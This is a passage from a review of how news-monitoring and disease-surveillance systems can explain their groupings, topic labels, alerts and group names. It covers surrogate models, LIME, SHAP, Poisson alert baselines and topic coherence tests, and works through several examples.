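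*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) first grouped articles by embedding similarity alone, with a threshold of 0.7, and got 22,147 groups. About a third of these contained articles from searches for different companies. Not all of those were false merges, since one event can involve two companies. The paper then required every group to have one company, one set of topic keywords and a span of at most a year, which raised the number of groups to 51,978. Anyone can check the explanation "same company, same topic, within a year", but it often did not hold for groups based on similarity alone.

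### Explaining a group as a whole

The simplest group-level explanation is a list of the people, organisations and places that the articles share. For the port city, the list would include the city, the mayor and the fire service, none of which distinguishes the plant from the depot. Listing the names that only some of the articles mention would work better, because the plant's owner and the depot's owner would both appear. Dates help for the same reason. *Story Forest* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020), which describes an older system built at the Chinese company Tencent, defined two articles as reporting one event if the incident had the same time and participants. However, a classifier trained on labelled examples classified each pair, so its results may not have matched the definition exactly.

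Another simple option is to show each article's nearest neighbours with their scores. A depot report might score 0.90 with other depot reports and at most 0.64 with any plant report, and that gap would show the analyst where to look. The lead article is less helpful than it seems, because in the company's system it comes from the outlet with the largest reach and may not be typical of the group.

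#### Surrogate classifiers

A surrogate is a second, more readable model that imitates the first. *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) describes the usual way to explain a group with a surrogate. Developers train a classifier to separate the group's articles from all others, then shuffle the values of one feature at a time and measure how much worse the predictions get. This finds the features that matter, but not how they combine. For example, it might rank the city's name and "explosion" at the top without showing that an article needs both to belong to the group.

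Mia, Pritom and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Event-themed Malicious Web Campaigns*, used a surrogate model with SHAP to explain groups of websites that exploited the war in Ukraine. They grouped the sites by majority vote among several clustering methods, so there was no single calculation to explain. The size of the home page and the number of pages on the site were important features, which is useful to know because an analyst might assume the groups were about the war.

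A surrogate is poorly suited to revealing false merges. One trained to separate the twenty port-city articles from the rest of the week's news could do so perfectly using only "explosion" and the city's name. It would not need "fireworks", because that word only helps tell articles within the group apart. A perfect score would therefore not be evidence that the group is right, or that the system used those words to form it. A surrogate also needs examples to learn from, and most news events have only one article.

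In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) rewrite the clustering method itself as a neural network, so attribution methods can trace each assignment back to the input features without a second model. In *Explainable cluster analysis*, Quetti, Ballante and colleagues (2026) explain the whole grouping instead of individual assignments. They repeat the clustering many times on resampled data, with a random selection of features each time, and measure how much the group labels reveal about each feature. Runs that produce well-separated groups count for more in each feature's final score. If place names ranked highest in a news system, analysts could expect false merges between events in the same city, but the ranking wouldn't show which groups to check.

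#### Groups built from a decision tree

Developers can also make the groups explainable from the start by using a decision tree to form them, an approach *ExKMC* (2020) calls explainable by design. The tree sorts articles with a series of questions, each about one feature, such as "Is the weight of the city's name above 1?" and then "Is the weight of 'fireworks' above 1?" Each end point of the tree is a group, and the answers that lead to it explain why its articles were grouped together.

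The restriction usually makes the groups worse. Laber and Murtinho (2021), in *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems*, define the price of explainability as the loss that nobody can avoid once the groups have to follow a tree. For one common measure of quality, based on the distance from each item to the centre of its group, *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) shows that the best tree costs at most

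1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

times as much as the best unrestricted grouping, where k is the number of groups. With three groups the limit is 2.5. With the 4,028 stories in the Slovene test set of Škvorc and colleagues it is about 9.9. This is a worst case, and the loss on real articles could be much smaller.

Trees suit news badly for other reasons. A tree with 4,028 end points needs at least 12 questions on its longest path, and may need many more. *Impossibility of Depth Reduction in Explainable Clustering* (2023) defines a separate measure of how much worse the grouping gets when the tree has to be shallow. The standard versions also need the number of groups in advance, and as Liu and colleagues note, no one knows beforehand how many events there will be in a day. Finally, the questions have to be about something readable, because a rule like "Is entry 212 above 0.03?" is precise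 but doesn't tell an analyst why the articles were grouped.

#### Maps

Many tools draw articles as dots on a flat map, with similar articles close together. This gives a quick impression of which groups are tight and which overlap, but the map has to distort the distances. For example, four articles on unrelated events may all be equally different from one another, but only three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart. If the software puts the four dots at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs are 41% further apart than the neighbours. Embeddings have hundreds of entries, so the distortions are greater and harder to predict. Analysts may treat touching dots as a reason to look up the similarity score, but not as a substitute for it.

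### A system with several kinds of explanation

In *Explainable AI Components for Narrative Map Extraction*, Keith, German and colleagues (2025) combined many of these methods in one tool and tested it with people. The tool draws a narrative map, a diagram in which each article stands for one event and lines connect the events into storylines. It explains why two events belong to one story, not why two articles report one event, but both tasks involve explaining a link between texts.

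The system turns the articles into embeddings and sorts them into broad topics. It scores how well two articles fit together based on their similarity and topics, and an optimisation program picks the connections that make the best overall map. Users can see the topics on a scatter plot, with keywords for each topic chosen by a version of tf-idf.

Every connection is labelled "Topical" if the topic part contributes more than half of the score, and "Similarity" otherwise. A connection can also be labelled "Entity" if the articles share names. Names that match only partly count in part. The software divides the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words across both, so "City Fire Service" and "Fire Service" overlap by two thirds. The labels partly describe the computation, since the score determines whether a connection is "Topical" or "Similarity".

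Clicking on the connection shows the details for its label, such as the shared names or topic keywords. For similarity, the system uses SHAP to show which words strengthened or weakened the connection. It runs SHAP only on the headline and first thirty words of each article, which usually contain the main facts of a news report. This keeps the explanation short, but later details can't appear in it, even if they affected the embedding. Each word also gets a single score, so the display doesn't show which word in the other article it matched.

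Users can also pick two events that the system did not connect and ask why. The system runs the same analysis and shows what kept them apart. News-monitoring systems could use this for suspected false splits, which are otherwise hard to investigate because the analyst has no link to click on. The system also marks important events and names each storyline, though the names have problems of their own.

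Ten people with backgrounds in computer science, communications and national security took part in the study. After 15 minutes of training on articles about COVID-19, they were asked to find as many insights as they could in 160 articles about the 2021 protests in Cuba, a subject most of them knew little about. Afterwards they rated statements about the explanations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

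| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The explanations made me trust the system more | 4.5 |
| The explanations were useful | 4.3 |
| The important events were relevant | 4.3 |
| The important events made the story easier to understand | 4.2 |
| The detailed explanations of connections were useful | 4.1 |
| The connection labels made sense | 4.0 |
| The connection labels were useful | 3.6 |
| The explanations of unconnected events were useful | 3.8 |
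| The storyline names were appropriate | 3.0 |
| The storyline names were relevant | 3.7 |
| The storyline names made the story easier to understand | 3.8 |

Participants preferred the detailed explanations of connections to the bare labels, and Keith and colleagues report that the word scores helped people check whether a connection was valid. Participants disliked explanations that were too long or too technical. They disagreed about the correctness of the storyline names, which five of the ten rated 1 or 2 and four rated 4 or 5.

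Keith and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped users develop appropriate trust. The ratings support the claim that users developed trust, but not that the trust was appropriate. No comparison group used another system or the same system without explanations, so the 4.5 rating reflects only how participants believed the explanations had affected them. Participants also had no easy way to tell whether the storylines were correct, as the paper acknowledges. Nine of the ten agreed that the explanations made them trust the system more, and five thought its storyline names were wrong. They may have sensibly trusted the connections and discounted the names, but they could have given the same ratings to a map full of false connections if the explanations looked reasonable.

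## How can a system show why it assigned a topic or raised an alert?

Topic labels are usually easier to explain than groups of articles, because the explanation only has to connect one article to one label. How well it can do this depends on the method that assigned the label. A developer can publish a short list of keywords in full, but nobody can read the billions of numbers inside a language model.

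### Keyword rules and word weights

World Monitor's *disease alert level* page gives the complete rule that an online dashboard uses to label news about disease. An item gets ALERT if its title or description contains "outbreak", "emergency", "epidemic" or "pandemic". It gets WARNING if it contains "warning", "spread" or "cases increasing", and WATCH if it contains none of these. To explain an ALERT, the software only has to highlight the matching word.

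An analyst who knows this rule can also predict its mistakes. "Ministry declares measles outbreak over" gets an ALERT, while "Forty children in hospital with unknown fever" gets only a WATCH. The second headline has no word to highlight as the reason for its label, so the software would have to explain the WATCH by listing the words it did not find. The rule is clear but crude, and World Monitor's page gives fair warning of this by describing the levels as an "opinionated newsroom triage signal".

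EMM's rules are more complicated, and a highlighted word may not be enough to explain a match. Steinberger, Pouliquen and van der Goot mention that a capital letter in a rule matches only a capital letter in the article. A rule containing "aids" therefore matches both "AIDS" and "hearing aids", while one containing "AIDS" does not match "hearing aids". An analyst who finds an article about hearing aids under a disease label needs to see the rule as well as the highlighted word.

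Developers of disease-monitoring systems moved away from pure keyword rules mainly to improve accuracy. *Explainable epidemiological thematic features for event based disease surveillance* (Menya, Interdonato and colleagues, 2024) traces this change in PADI-Web, a French system that searches online news for animal diseases. The first version used a list of outbreak keywords, the second added classifiers trained on labelled articles, and the third also classifies individual sentences.

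The most readable of these learned classifiers are linear. They give each word a weight, as some of EMM's rules do, but a program chooses the weights to fit the labelled examples. In one common type, logistic regression, the score is

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where b is a starting value, each w is a word's weight, and each x is 1 if the article contains the word and 0 if it does not. The probability that the label applies is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With some invented weights for "disease outbreak", the classifier can separate the report of tuberculosis at a Polish school from the article about a song that mentions "tuberculosis" and "sick".

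| | School article | Song article |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| "tuberculosis" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "sick" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "hospital" | 1.1 | absent |
| "song" | absent | −1.5 |
| Score | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Probability | 0.87 | 0.33 |

Each column is a complete and faithful explanation. But real classifiers have thousands of weights, so the software would probably show only the largest few, which would not add up to the score. The weights also depend on one another. If "hospital" and "ward" nearly always occur together in the training articles, the program may give most of the weight to either one, so a low weight is not evidence that a word has little to do with the topic.

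### LIME

For classifiers without readable weights, developers can fit a small linear model that imitates the classifier around a single article. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced this method in *Why Should I Trust You?* under the name LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. For a news article, it has five steps:

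1. List the words in the article.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of words removed.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives for the label.
4. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more.
5. Choose a small number of words, K, and fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities using only those words.

The weights of the K words are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

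Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D from the original. The developer chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

A small example shows what LIME can and can't capture. A classifier might give "chemical accident" a probability of 0.90 if an article contains both "chemical" and "explosion", and 0.10 otherwise. Keeping or removing each of these two words gives four possible copies of the article, and LIME fits its model to them.

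| Words left in the copy | Classifier | Weight of the copy | LIME's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chemical" and "explosion" | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 |
| "chemical" only | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| "explosion" only | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.1 | −0.43 |

LIME gives each word a score of 0.64. The scores correctly identify both words as important but understate the effect of removing one, which lowers the classifier's probability by 0.80. No linear model can represent the rule that the article needs both words, and this one predicts a negative probability for the last copy. The scores also depend on how much weight the distant copies get. If all four copies had the same weight, each word would score only 0.40.

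Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may not be able to produce a faithful explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the article. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. If the fit were poor in this example, an analyst would know to treat the 0.64 with some suspicion.

An explanation that treats an article as a set of words cannot show that a classifier responded to the article's length or word order. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a similar problem with images. If a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of image regions can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere.

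The random copies LIME makes of an article can also affect its explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to it. A developer can check a particular news system by running LIME several times on the same article. If the top words change from run to run, the analyst shouldn't see them without a warning.

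LIME can still reveal serious problems. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier labelled 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Without the headers, the classifier learned to use the names of people who posted often.

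News articles have their own equivalents of headers. If one newspaper supplies most of the training articles about health, a classifier may learn that newspaper's name or the invitation to subscribe at the bottom of each page. It would do well in tests on the same newspapers and badly on any others. The accuracy figure would not reveal this, but a list containing "subscribe" and "newsletter" would. (LIME's tests with people come later, with the other studies of whether explanations help.)

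### Passages and similar articles

Many analysts would rather read a passage from the article than a list of word scores. The academic publisher Springer Nature has used passages as explanations since well before language models became common, though for books rather than news. *Improving Editorial Workflow and Metadata Quality at Springer Nature* (Salatino, Osborne and colleagues, 2019) describes the publisher's tool, which suggests topics for volumes of computer-science conference papers. These volumes can have more than 100 chapters.

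For each topic, editors can open a list of the text excerpts that triggered it, with the number of chapters that contain each one. The list for "natural language processing" might include entries such as "language processing (6)", "text mining (6)" and "information extraction (4)". The tool finds some topics by matching their names and others through embeddings, so it can suggest "online communities" for a chapter that never uses the phrase but names several social networks. When a topic comes from embeddings, editors can see which text led to it but not why the embeddings placed the two close together.

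Editors reported that they had several times assumed a suggested topic was wrong, then opened the explanation and found that several chapters did cover it. The excerpts were useful here because the editors could check the topic against the text itself. But Salatino and colleagues do not count these occasions, and they describe none in which an excerpt showed an editor that a topic was wrong. The tool does suggest wrong topics. On 70 research papers that experts had labelled, only 73% of its topics were correct, although mistakes about single papers matter less across a whole book.

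Nine editors tried the tool for about half an hour and then answered a questionnaire. All were positive about it. Six found the topics accurate, but three junior editors did not feel able to judge them and usually asked a senior colleague. An excerpt can show a junior editor that chapters mention text mining, but the editor still has to know whether that is a good reason to choose the topic.

The editors also preferred a simpler way of choosing how many topics to see. In an earlier version, they chose a setting from 1 to 5, and an algorithm picked a set of topics that summarised the book. The replacement is a slider that sets the minimum number of chapters a topic must appear in. Salatino and colleagues think the old algorithm may have given better summaries, but the editors liked being able to predict what the slider would do.

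A news system could use the same display for a group of articles. If the port-city group had the label "chemical accident", the explanation might read "chemical plant (12), toxic smoke (7)". An analyst who knew the group contained twenty articles would want to know about the other eight, which are the reports on the fireworks depot.

Another option is to show similar articles that people have already labelled. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds, say, the five labelled articles whose embeddings are closest to the new article's and gives the new article their most common label. Those five articles are a faithful explanation because they determined the label. An analyst who sees that two of the five have the wrong label can also correct them. For any other kind of classifier, a list of similar articles is only an analogy, since the classifier did not use the list to choose the label.

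Even a real nearest-neighbour classifier may have no article to show an analyst, because the nearest examples may be artificial. Abbood, Ullrich and colleagues (2020) tested such a classifier for *EventEpi*, software they built at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public-health institute. Staff there read articles about disease and record the relevant ones in a database, but they had recorded only 164 of 3,236 articles from 2018. To give the classifiers more relevant examples, the researchers generated artificial ones, each at a random point between the embeddings of two real articles, until there were as many relevant examples as irrelevant ones.

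By that stage, about 95% of the relevant training examples were artificial, so the example nearest to a new article could be a list of numbers with no text behind it. The software could show the two real articles used to create that example, but neither is necessarily close to the new article.

### What disease-news classifiers respond to

For EventEpi, Abbood and colleagues preferred logistic regression to the nearest-neighbour method. Logistic regression found 82% of the relevant articles in the test, but about six in every seven articles it flagged were irrelevant, so the researchers recommend using the scores to sort articles rather than to hide any.

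However, they explained a different model, a neural network that found only 55% of the relevant articles. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and passes the score back through the layers until every word has a share. The display colours words red if they supported the label "relevant" and blue if they counted against it.

In the one example Abbood and colleagues published, the network correctly labelled an article about schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. The name of the disease, the number "500" and the word for the type of drug used against it were red. They find this sensible, because a large number of cases of a dangerous disease should interest a health agency. The article's other case numbers were slightly blue. They admit that this does not necessarily make sense, but suggest that an outbreak may matter less if half the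 patients are already receiving treatment. A person could reasonably think this, but nothing in the display shows that the network used that reason.

These highlights explain only the network, and an analyst who saw them next to a score from the logistic regression would have an explanation of the wrong model. Abbood and colleagues suggest methods such as LIME for the other models. For the logistic regression, an exact explanation is available with less work. Its input is the average of the embeddings of all the words in the article, and the older type of embedding they used gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. For an article of n words with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the score is therefore

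s = b + w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n = b + (w·e₁)/n + … + (w·eₙ)/n

where w is the classifier's list of weights and w·e means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each term belongs to one word, so the software could colour the words by their exact contributions. The model that performed best was also the easier one to explain.

Whichever model it uses, EventEpi learns from what staff at one institute chose to record in one year. If they tended to leave out a disease because another team handled it, the classifier would probably learn to treat articles about that disease as irrelevant. The explanation could show that the disease's name counted against an article, but not that staff had left the disease out because another team handled it.

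Menya and colleagues studied a classifier's behavior across many articles instead of explaining its decisions one at a time. They trained a language model on PADI-Web articles to separate reports of animal-disease outbreaks from other news, then used SHAP, the method based on Shapley values, to measure how much different kinds of words contributed to the label "relevant".

| Kind of word | Mentions | Total contribution | Contribution per mention |
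|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak keyword | 26 | 21.3 | 0.82 |
| Disease | 33 | 24.0 | 0.73 |
| Host animal | 46 | 9.3 | 0.20 |
| Symptom | 20 | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| Organisation | 337 | 29.4 | 0.09 |
| Number of cases | 246 | 15.8 | 0.06 |
| Location | 264 | 16.5 | 0.06 |
| Date | 387 | 16.0 | 0.04 |
| Time | 28 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Menya and colleagues conclude that biomedical words have the most influence and words about time and place the least. That is true per mention, but organisations contributed the most in total because articles mention them so often, and locations contributed more in total than host animals. Per-mention figures are better for finding out what a single word does, and totals for finding out what the classifier relies on overall.

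Either way, one mention of a date has little effect on the label. That may be fine for deciding whether an article is about an outbreak, but it suggests the classifier could also accept an article marking the anniversary of an old outbreak. Another part of the system would have to check when the outbreak happened.

PADI-Web's older classifier had assigned the labels on most of the 70,707 training and test articles, and a person then checked and corrected them. The new classifier's word scores may therefore partly reflect what the older one had learned. On a separate set of 800 articles labelled by people, the new classifier was right 97% of the time, so what it learned from the older one can't be reducing its accuracy much on articles of that kind.

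### Language models that quote their evidence

A language model can assign a topic from a written definition, without labelled examples, and can also give a reason and a quotation from the article. The quotation is more useful than the reason because a program can confirm that it wasn't invented by searching for the exact words in the article, and the analyst can then judge whether it supports the label. However, neither the quotation nor the reason necessarily shows what led the model to choose the label.

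How developers divide up the task affects how accurate the labels are and how easily an analyst can check them. Trajkov, Grobelnik and Mladenic Grobelnik (2025) tested this in *BetweenTheLines*, a study of Slovene news. Their software classifies each newspaper's article on an event by whether it confirms, partly confirms, contradicts or does not mention a claim. It does not assign topics, but labelling an article with a topic is a similar kind of judgement.

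In the first version, a single prompt contained all the articles and instructions. In the second, one prompt extracted a list of claims from all the articles, and a separate prompt for each article then compared that article with the list. The researchers checked 797 of the resulting labels by hand. The error rate was 33.0% with the single prompt and 4.67% with separate prompts. Major errors, such as marking a claim as confirmed when the article never mentions it, fell from 28.0% to 0.79%.

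The improvement is so large that some of it is almost certainly real, but the comparison was not perfectly fair. The study covered only five events, and the two versions extracted and labelled different claims, 42 in the first and 71 in the second. The second version's instructions also told the model to choose "partly" over "not mentioned" if in doubt. Wrongly choosing "partly" counts as a minor error, so this instruction could have helped reduce the major errors. The software used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes with long prompts, so they may gain less from separate prompts.

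Separate prompts also leave a record that shows the analyst whether a mistake arose because the first step extracted the claim badly or because a later step misread the article. A single prompt produces only a finished table, which doesn't show this. Developers could split up a topic such as "disease outbreak" in the same way, by asking whether the article reports actual cases of a disease, whether they are recent, and which sentence reports them. The analyst would then see that the song about tuberculosis failed at the first question.

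A system can also use several models and show how they voted. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of whether markets respond when US administrations talk about the central bank, used three language models to label news articles as "hawkish" (favouring higher interest rates), "dovish" (favouring lower ones) or not relevant, and kept the label with the most votes. Three economics students also labelled a sample, so the researchers could compare the models with people on 224 articles. Analysts can start by checking the labels that won by two votes to one, although the vote doesn't explain why a label was chosen. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

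### Why this alert, and why now?

Most alerts report a change, so a useful explanation has to show what the system compared with what. To detect breaking news, EMM compares the number of articles and the number of different sources in the last 30 minutes with the numbers over longer periods. According to Steinberger, Pouliquen and van der Goot, large new groups of articles and groups that are growing quickly then trigger an email to subscribers. An explanation could be as short as "six articles from five sources in the last 30 minutes; average over the previous four hours, one article per half hour".

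MedISys makes the other comparison, between the past day and a two-week average, for pairs such as Poland and tuberculosis. It adjusts for the day of the week and displays the alerts as a row of coloured bars, from red for the highest to blue for the lowest. The colour helps an analyst decide which alert to open first, but the analyst also needs the underlying numbers to decide whether to believe it.

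Suppose a system normally finds four distinct reports a day about tuberculosis in Poland, and on Tuesday it counts twelve. If reports arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k reports is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

where λ is the expected number, here 4. Adding up the probabilities for 0 to 11 reports and subtracting the total from 1 gives a probability of about 0.0009 for twelve or more. That would happen by chance on about one day in three years, so the alert looks well justified.

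The analyst then opens the twelve articles and finds that nine of them reprint one agency report. The system's duplicate check missed them because the newspapers had changed the headline and cut the last few paragraphs. Counting those nine as one leaves four distinct reports. The probability of four or more is 0.57, so Tuesday's count was not unusual.

Counting different sources, as EMM does for breaking news, would not have prevented this, because the nine reprints come from nine different newspapers. An alert should therefore show its baseline and its count of distinct reports, for example "12 articles, 4 distinct reports, 4 expected". The baseline must also count distinct reports, because including every reprint in it will hide real increases.

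Reprints carry some information, since nine editors thought the story was worth printing. Even when the number of reports is normal, one of them can be exceptional, such as a report of the first case of a new drug-resistant strain. The numbers show why the system raised the alert, but the analyst still has to read the four reports.

#### Choosing the baseline

The probability depends a good deal on the baseline. If newspapers publish five reports on each weekday and an average of 1.5 on each weekend day, the average over the week is four, but the expected number on a Tuesday is five. A single day with 60 reports last week would also raise a plain 14-day average from four to eight.

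| Situation | Count | Expected | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole week | 12 | 4 | 0.0009 |
| Average for weekdays | 12 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 14-day average that includes an old spike | 12 | 8 | 0.11 |
| Distinct reports only | 4 | 4 | 0.57 |

The old spike is the most worrying of these because it could hide a second outbreak soon after the first. *episomer*, a tool from the EU's disease control agency (ECDC), looks for unusual numbers of posts on the social network Bluesky. It reduces this risk by giving earlier outliers less weight in the baseline. Users choose how many days the baseline covers and can exclude posts that quote other posts, much like excluding reprints of news articles. The dashboard also shows the most frequent words, hashtags and links, so an analyst can often tell what people are discussing before reading any posts.

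Episomer also lets users set the false positive rate, the share of ordinary days on which they will accept an alert. A system that tracks 100 diseases in 200 countries makes 20,000 comparisons a day, so even a false positive rate of 0.0009 would produce about 18 chance alerts daily. An analyst who sees one of them with the note "probability 0.0009" may think such an alert is rare unless the explanation also gives the number of comparisons.

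The Poisson calculation underestimates how often high counts occur in news. One report leads other journalists to write their own, so even distinct reports come in bursts. In *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?*, Collier (2011) compared five alert methods on 18 sets of daily news counts, judging the alerts against postings on ProMED-mail, where experts moderate reports of outbreaks. The study also found problems that a different formula can't solve, including sudden drops on certain days of the week, biased reporting, and counts for whole countries that are too coarse for some outbreaks. An analyst would find "alerts like this one matched an expert posting 40% of the time" (an invented figure) more useful than a theoretical probability.

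All these methods depend on knowing what to count, which is difficult when a disease has no name yet. In *Real-time and Explainable Detection of Epidemics with Global News Data*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2022) propose looking at themes in the news instead. Their method turns worldwide news data into a graph and groups related themes to detect an epidemic before anyone has gathered information about the disease. They tested it on past epidemics, including COVID-19. An explanation based on themes could show an analyst that, say, coverage of hospitals, quarantine and travel restrictions had risen together in one region, which a count for a named disease would miss.

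#### Scores for significance

*Identifying Early Warning Signals from News Using Network Community Detection* (Le Vine, Boxer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system used by the reinsurance company Swiss Re. The system processes about 100,000 articles a day and picks out a few events that could affect life and health insurance, such as the approval of a very expensive drug. It explains each alert with three scores instead of a single count, so that users can see the answer to "Why do I see this event?"

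The system first extracts keywords from the articles and links those that occur together. A set of closely linked keywords represents an event. The relevance score is the sum of the strengths of its links, so it is high for events whose keywords often appear together. Novelty is high if the keywords were rare in the previous year's news, or if familiar keywords appear in an unexpected combination. The last score, virality, measures how many sources covered the event in a short time:

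virality = 0.7 × (sources in the busiest period) + 0.3 × (that number ÷ all sources in the time window)

In practice, virality is a count of sources. The count has a weight of 0.7, and the other quantity, with a weight of 0.3, is a fraction that can't exceed 1. The fraction can therefore never add more than 0.3, which is less than half the effect of one extra source. With ten sources in the busiest period and twenty altogether, virality is 7 + 0.15 = 7.15. Nine newspapers that reprint an agency report would raise it almost as much as nine that sent their own reporters.

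To combine the three scores, the system ranks each event against the others in its batch on each score, converts the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1, and adds them up. Any rank above a threshold, such as 0.9, counts as 1, so events above the threshold on all three scores get a total of 3. Users prefer this because it gives them a clear list. But a 3 means only that an event stood out from the rest of its batch, so in a quiet week an event that isn't very important could get one.

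None of the scores measures whether an event matters to the business, which Swiss Re leaves to its experts. Le Vine and colleagues asked one medical expert to review the 21 COVID-19 events from April and early May 2020 that had the highest possible total score, 3. The expert considered 18 of them important or possibly important, which is a good result for a list drawn from about 6,700 articles, and 13 contained information that was new to the expert. The other three were unimportant, and Le Vine and colleagues found no obvious pattern that distinguished them. The expert saw no events with low scores, so the review can't show how much the scores helped. It also did not test whether users understood the scores.

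## Do group names and summaries describe what is in the group?

An analyst with forty alerts to get through in a morning will not open every article. For most groups, the only explanation the analyst sees is a name, a few keywords or a short summary, and they decide from that whether to read on.

### How groups get their names

The oldest method averages each word's tf-idf weight over all the articles in the group and lists the few words with the highest averages. Suppose the twelve reports on the chemical plant all have the weights of article A from the earlier example, and the eight on the fireworks depot all have the weights of article B.

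| Word | Weight in plant reports | Weight in depot reports | Average over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's name | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| "explosion" | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| "chemical" | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| "fireworks" | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| "plant" | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

If the program displays three keywords, the group seems to be about a chemical explosion. "Fireworks" appears only if the program displays a fourth, and even then an analyst could think the articles describe one accident at a fireworks factory. Showing the number of articles for each word, as in "chemical (12), fireworks (8)", would make it much easier to notice that the group covers more than one event.

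Other programs extract phrases. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) compares its method with one of these programs, which takes candidate words and phrases from the whole collection and scores each by how popular it is in the group, how well it distinguishes the group from others, and how informative it is. The five highest-scoring candidates become the group's label. In Tarekegn's system, the language model that labels each group also matches it to a standard list of news topics.

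A language model can write a more natural name, but having it read every article in a large group is expensive. *CLUE* (Maitra, Kwon and Li, 2026) groups sentences by the type of event they report, such as an attack or an election. GPT-4 Turbo then names each group after reading the five sentences nearest to its centre. In a news collection of 6,676 sentences, it reads only 250. EMM similarly titles a group after its most central article.

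### What the centre leaves out

The centre of a group is the average of its articles' lists of numbers. The last column of the table shows the centre of the port-city group. The cosine similarity to this centre is 0.94 for a plant report and 0.86 for a depot report, so the twelve most central articles are all about the plant. A language model that read the five most central articles would probably name the group "Chemical plant explosion". That name would fit those five articles but would be wrong for the eight depot reports among the group's twenty articles.

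A vaguer name can also hide the false merge. "Explosion shakes port city" is true of all twenty articles, so an analyst could check it against each one without finding a mistake.

Real articles vary more than these, so a depot report might sometimes be among the central five, but the centre will usually be closer to the articles about the larger event. If the model read five articles chosen at random instead, at least one would be about the depot 95% of the time. If only one article in twenty were about another event, though, five random articles would include it just 25% of the time. Developers could therefore also give the model the articles furthest from the centre and ask whether one name fits them all.

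### Intruder tests and coherence scores

The best-known tests of keyword lists come from research on topic models. A topic model learns topics from a collection of documents. Each topic is a list of words and their probabilities, and the model treats every document as a mixture of topics. Researchers commonly judged these models by held-out likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the words of documents it has not seen. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang et al., 2009) asked people to judge the topics instead.

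Mayhew's 2013 slides on *Reading Tea Leaves* describe the word intrusion test. The researchers pick a topic at random, take its five most probable words, and add a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. They shuffle the six words and ask workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find the intruder. For example, "goalkeeper" is easy to spot among "explosion", "smoke", "firefighters", "injured" and "evacuation". If a topic's own words have little in common, people can only guess. In the topic intrusion test, people see a document alongside several topics and look for the topic that does not fit the document.

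Chang et al. found that models with better held-out likelihood may produce less meaningful topics. A developer who chooses a model for its statistical fit could therefore end up with keywords that make less sense to analysts.

The port-city group would easily pass the word intrusion test because words about the two explosions go well together, but the test doesn't measure whether the articles belong together. Topic intrusion is closer to what an analyst needs because it compares keywords with a document, but a report on the depot also fits "explosion, smoke, firefighters". A harder test for news groups would mix a few of the group's headlines with one about a different event in the same city and ask people to find the intruder. They should find it easily if the group contains one event and struggle if it contains two.

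Tests with people are slow, so researchers developed automatic coherence scores, which depend on how often a topic's words occur together in a reference collection. A common version for two words, a and b, is

NPMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] / −log P(a, b)

where P(a) is the share of articles that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means that the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always do. Suppose that in 100,000 articles "explosion" occurs in 1,000, "fireworks" in 500, and both in 100. Chance predicts only 5 articles with both, so the score is log 20 / log 1,000 = 0.43. Fireworks do often explode, so the score counts in favour of the false merge.

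*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic coherence scores with human ratings and word intrusion tests for one classical and two neural topic models on two document collections. There was a clear winner on the automatic scores in cases where the human judgements showed none. Newer neural models had been outscoring classical ones on automatic coherence, but readers may not notice some of that apparent progress.

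Developers now also ask language models to rate groups. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, GPT-4o mini rated how coherent and uniform the groups of passages were for each of 13 crises. The researchers also computed DBCV, a standard measure of whether groups are dense and well separated. The two scores correlated at only 0.4. Both scales run from −1 to 1, but the language model's scores ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 and DBCV from 0.25 to 0.69.

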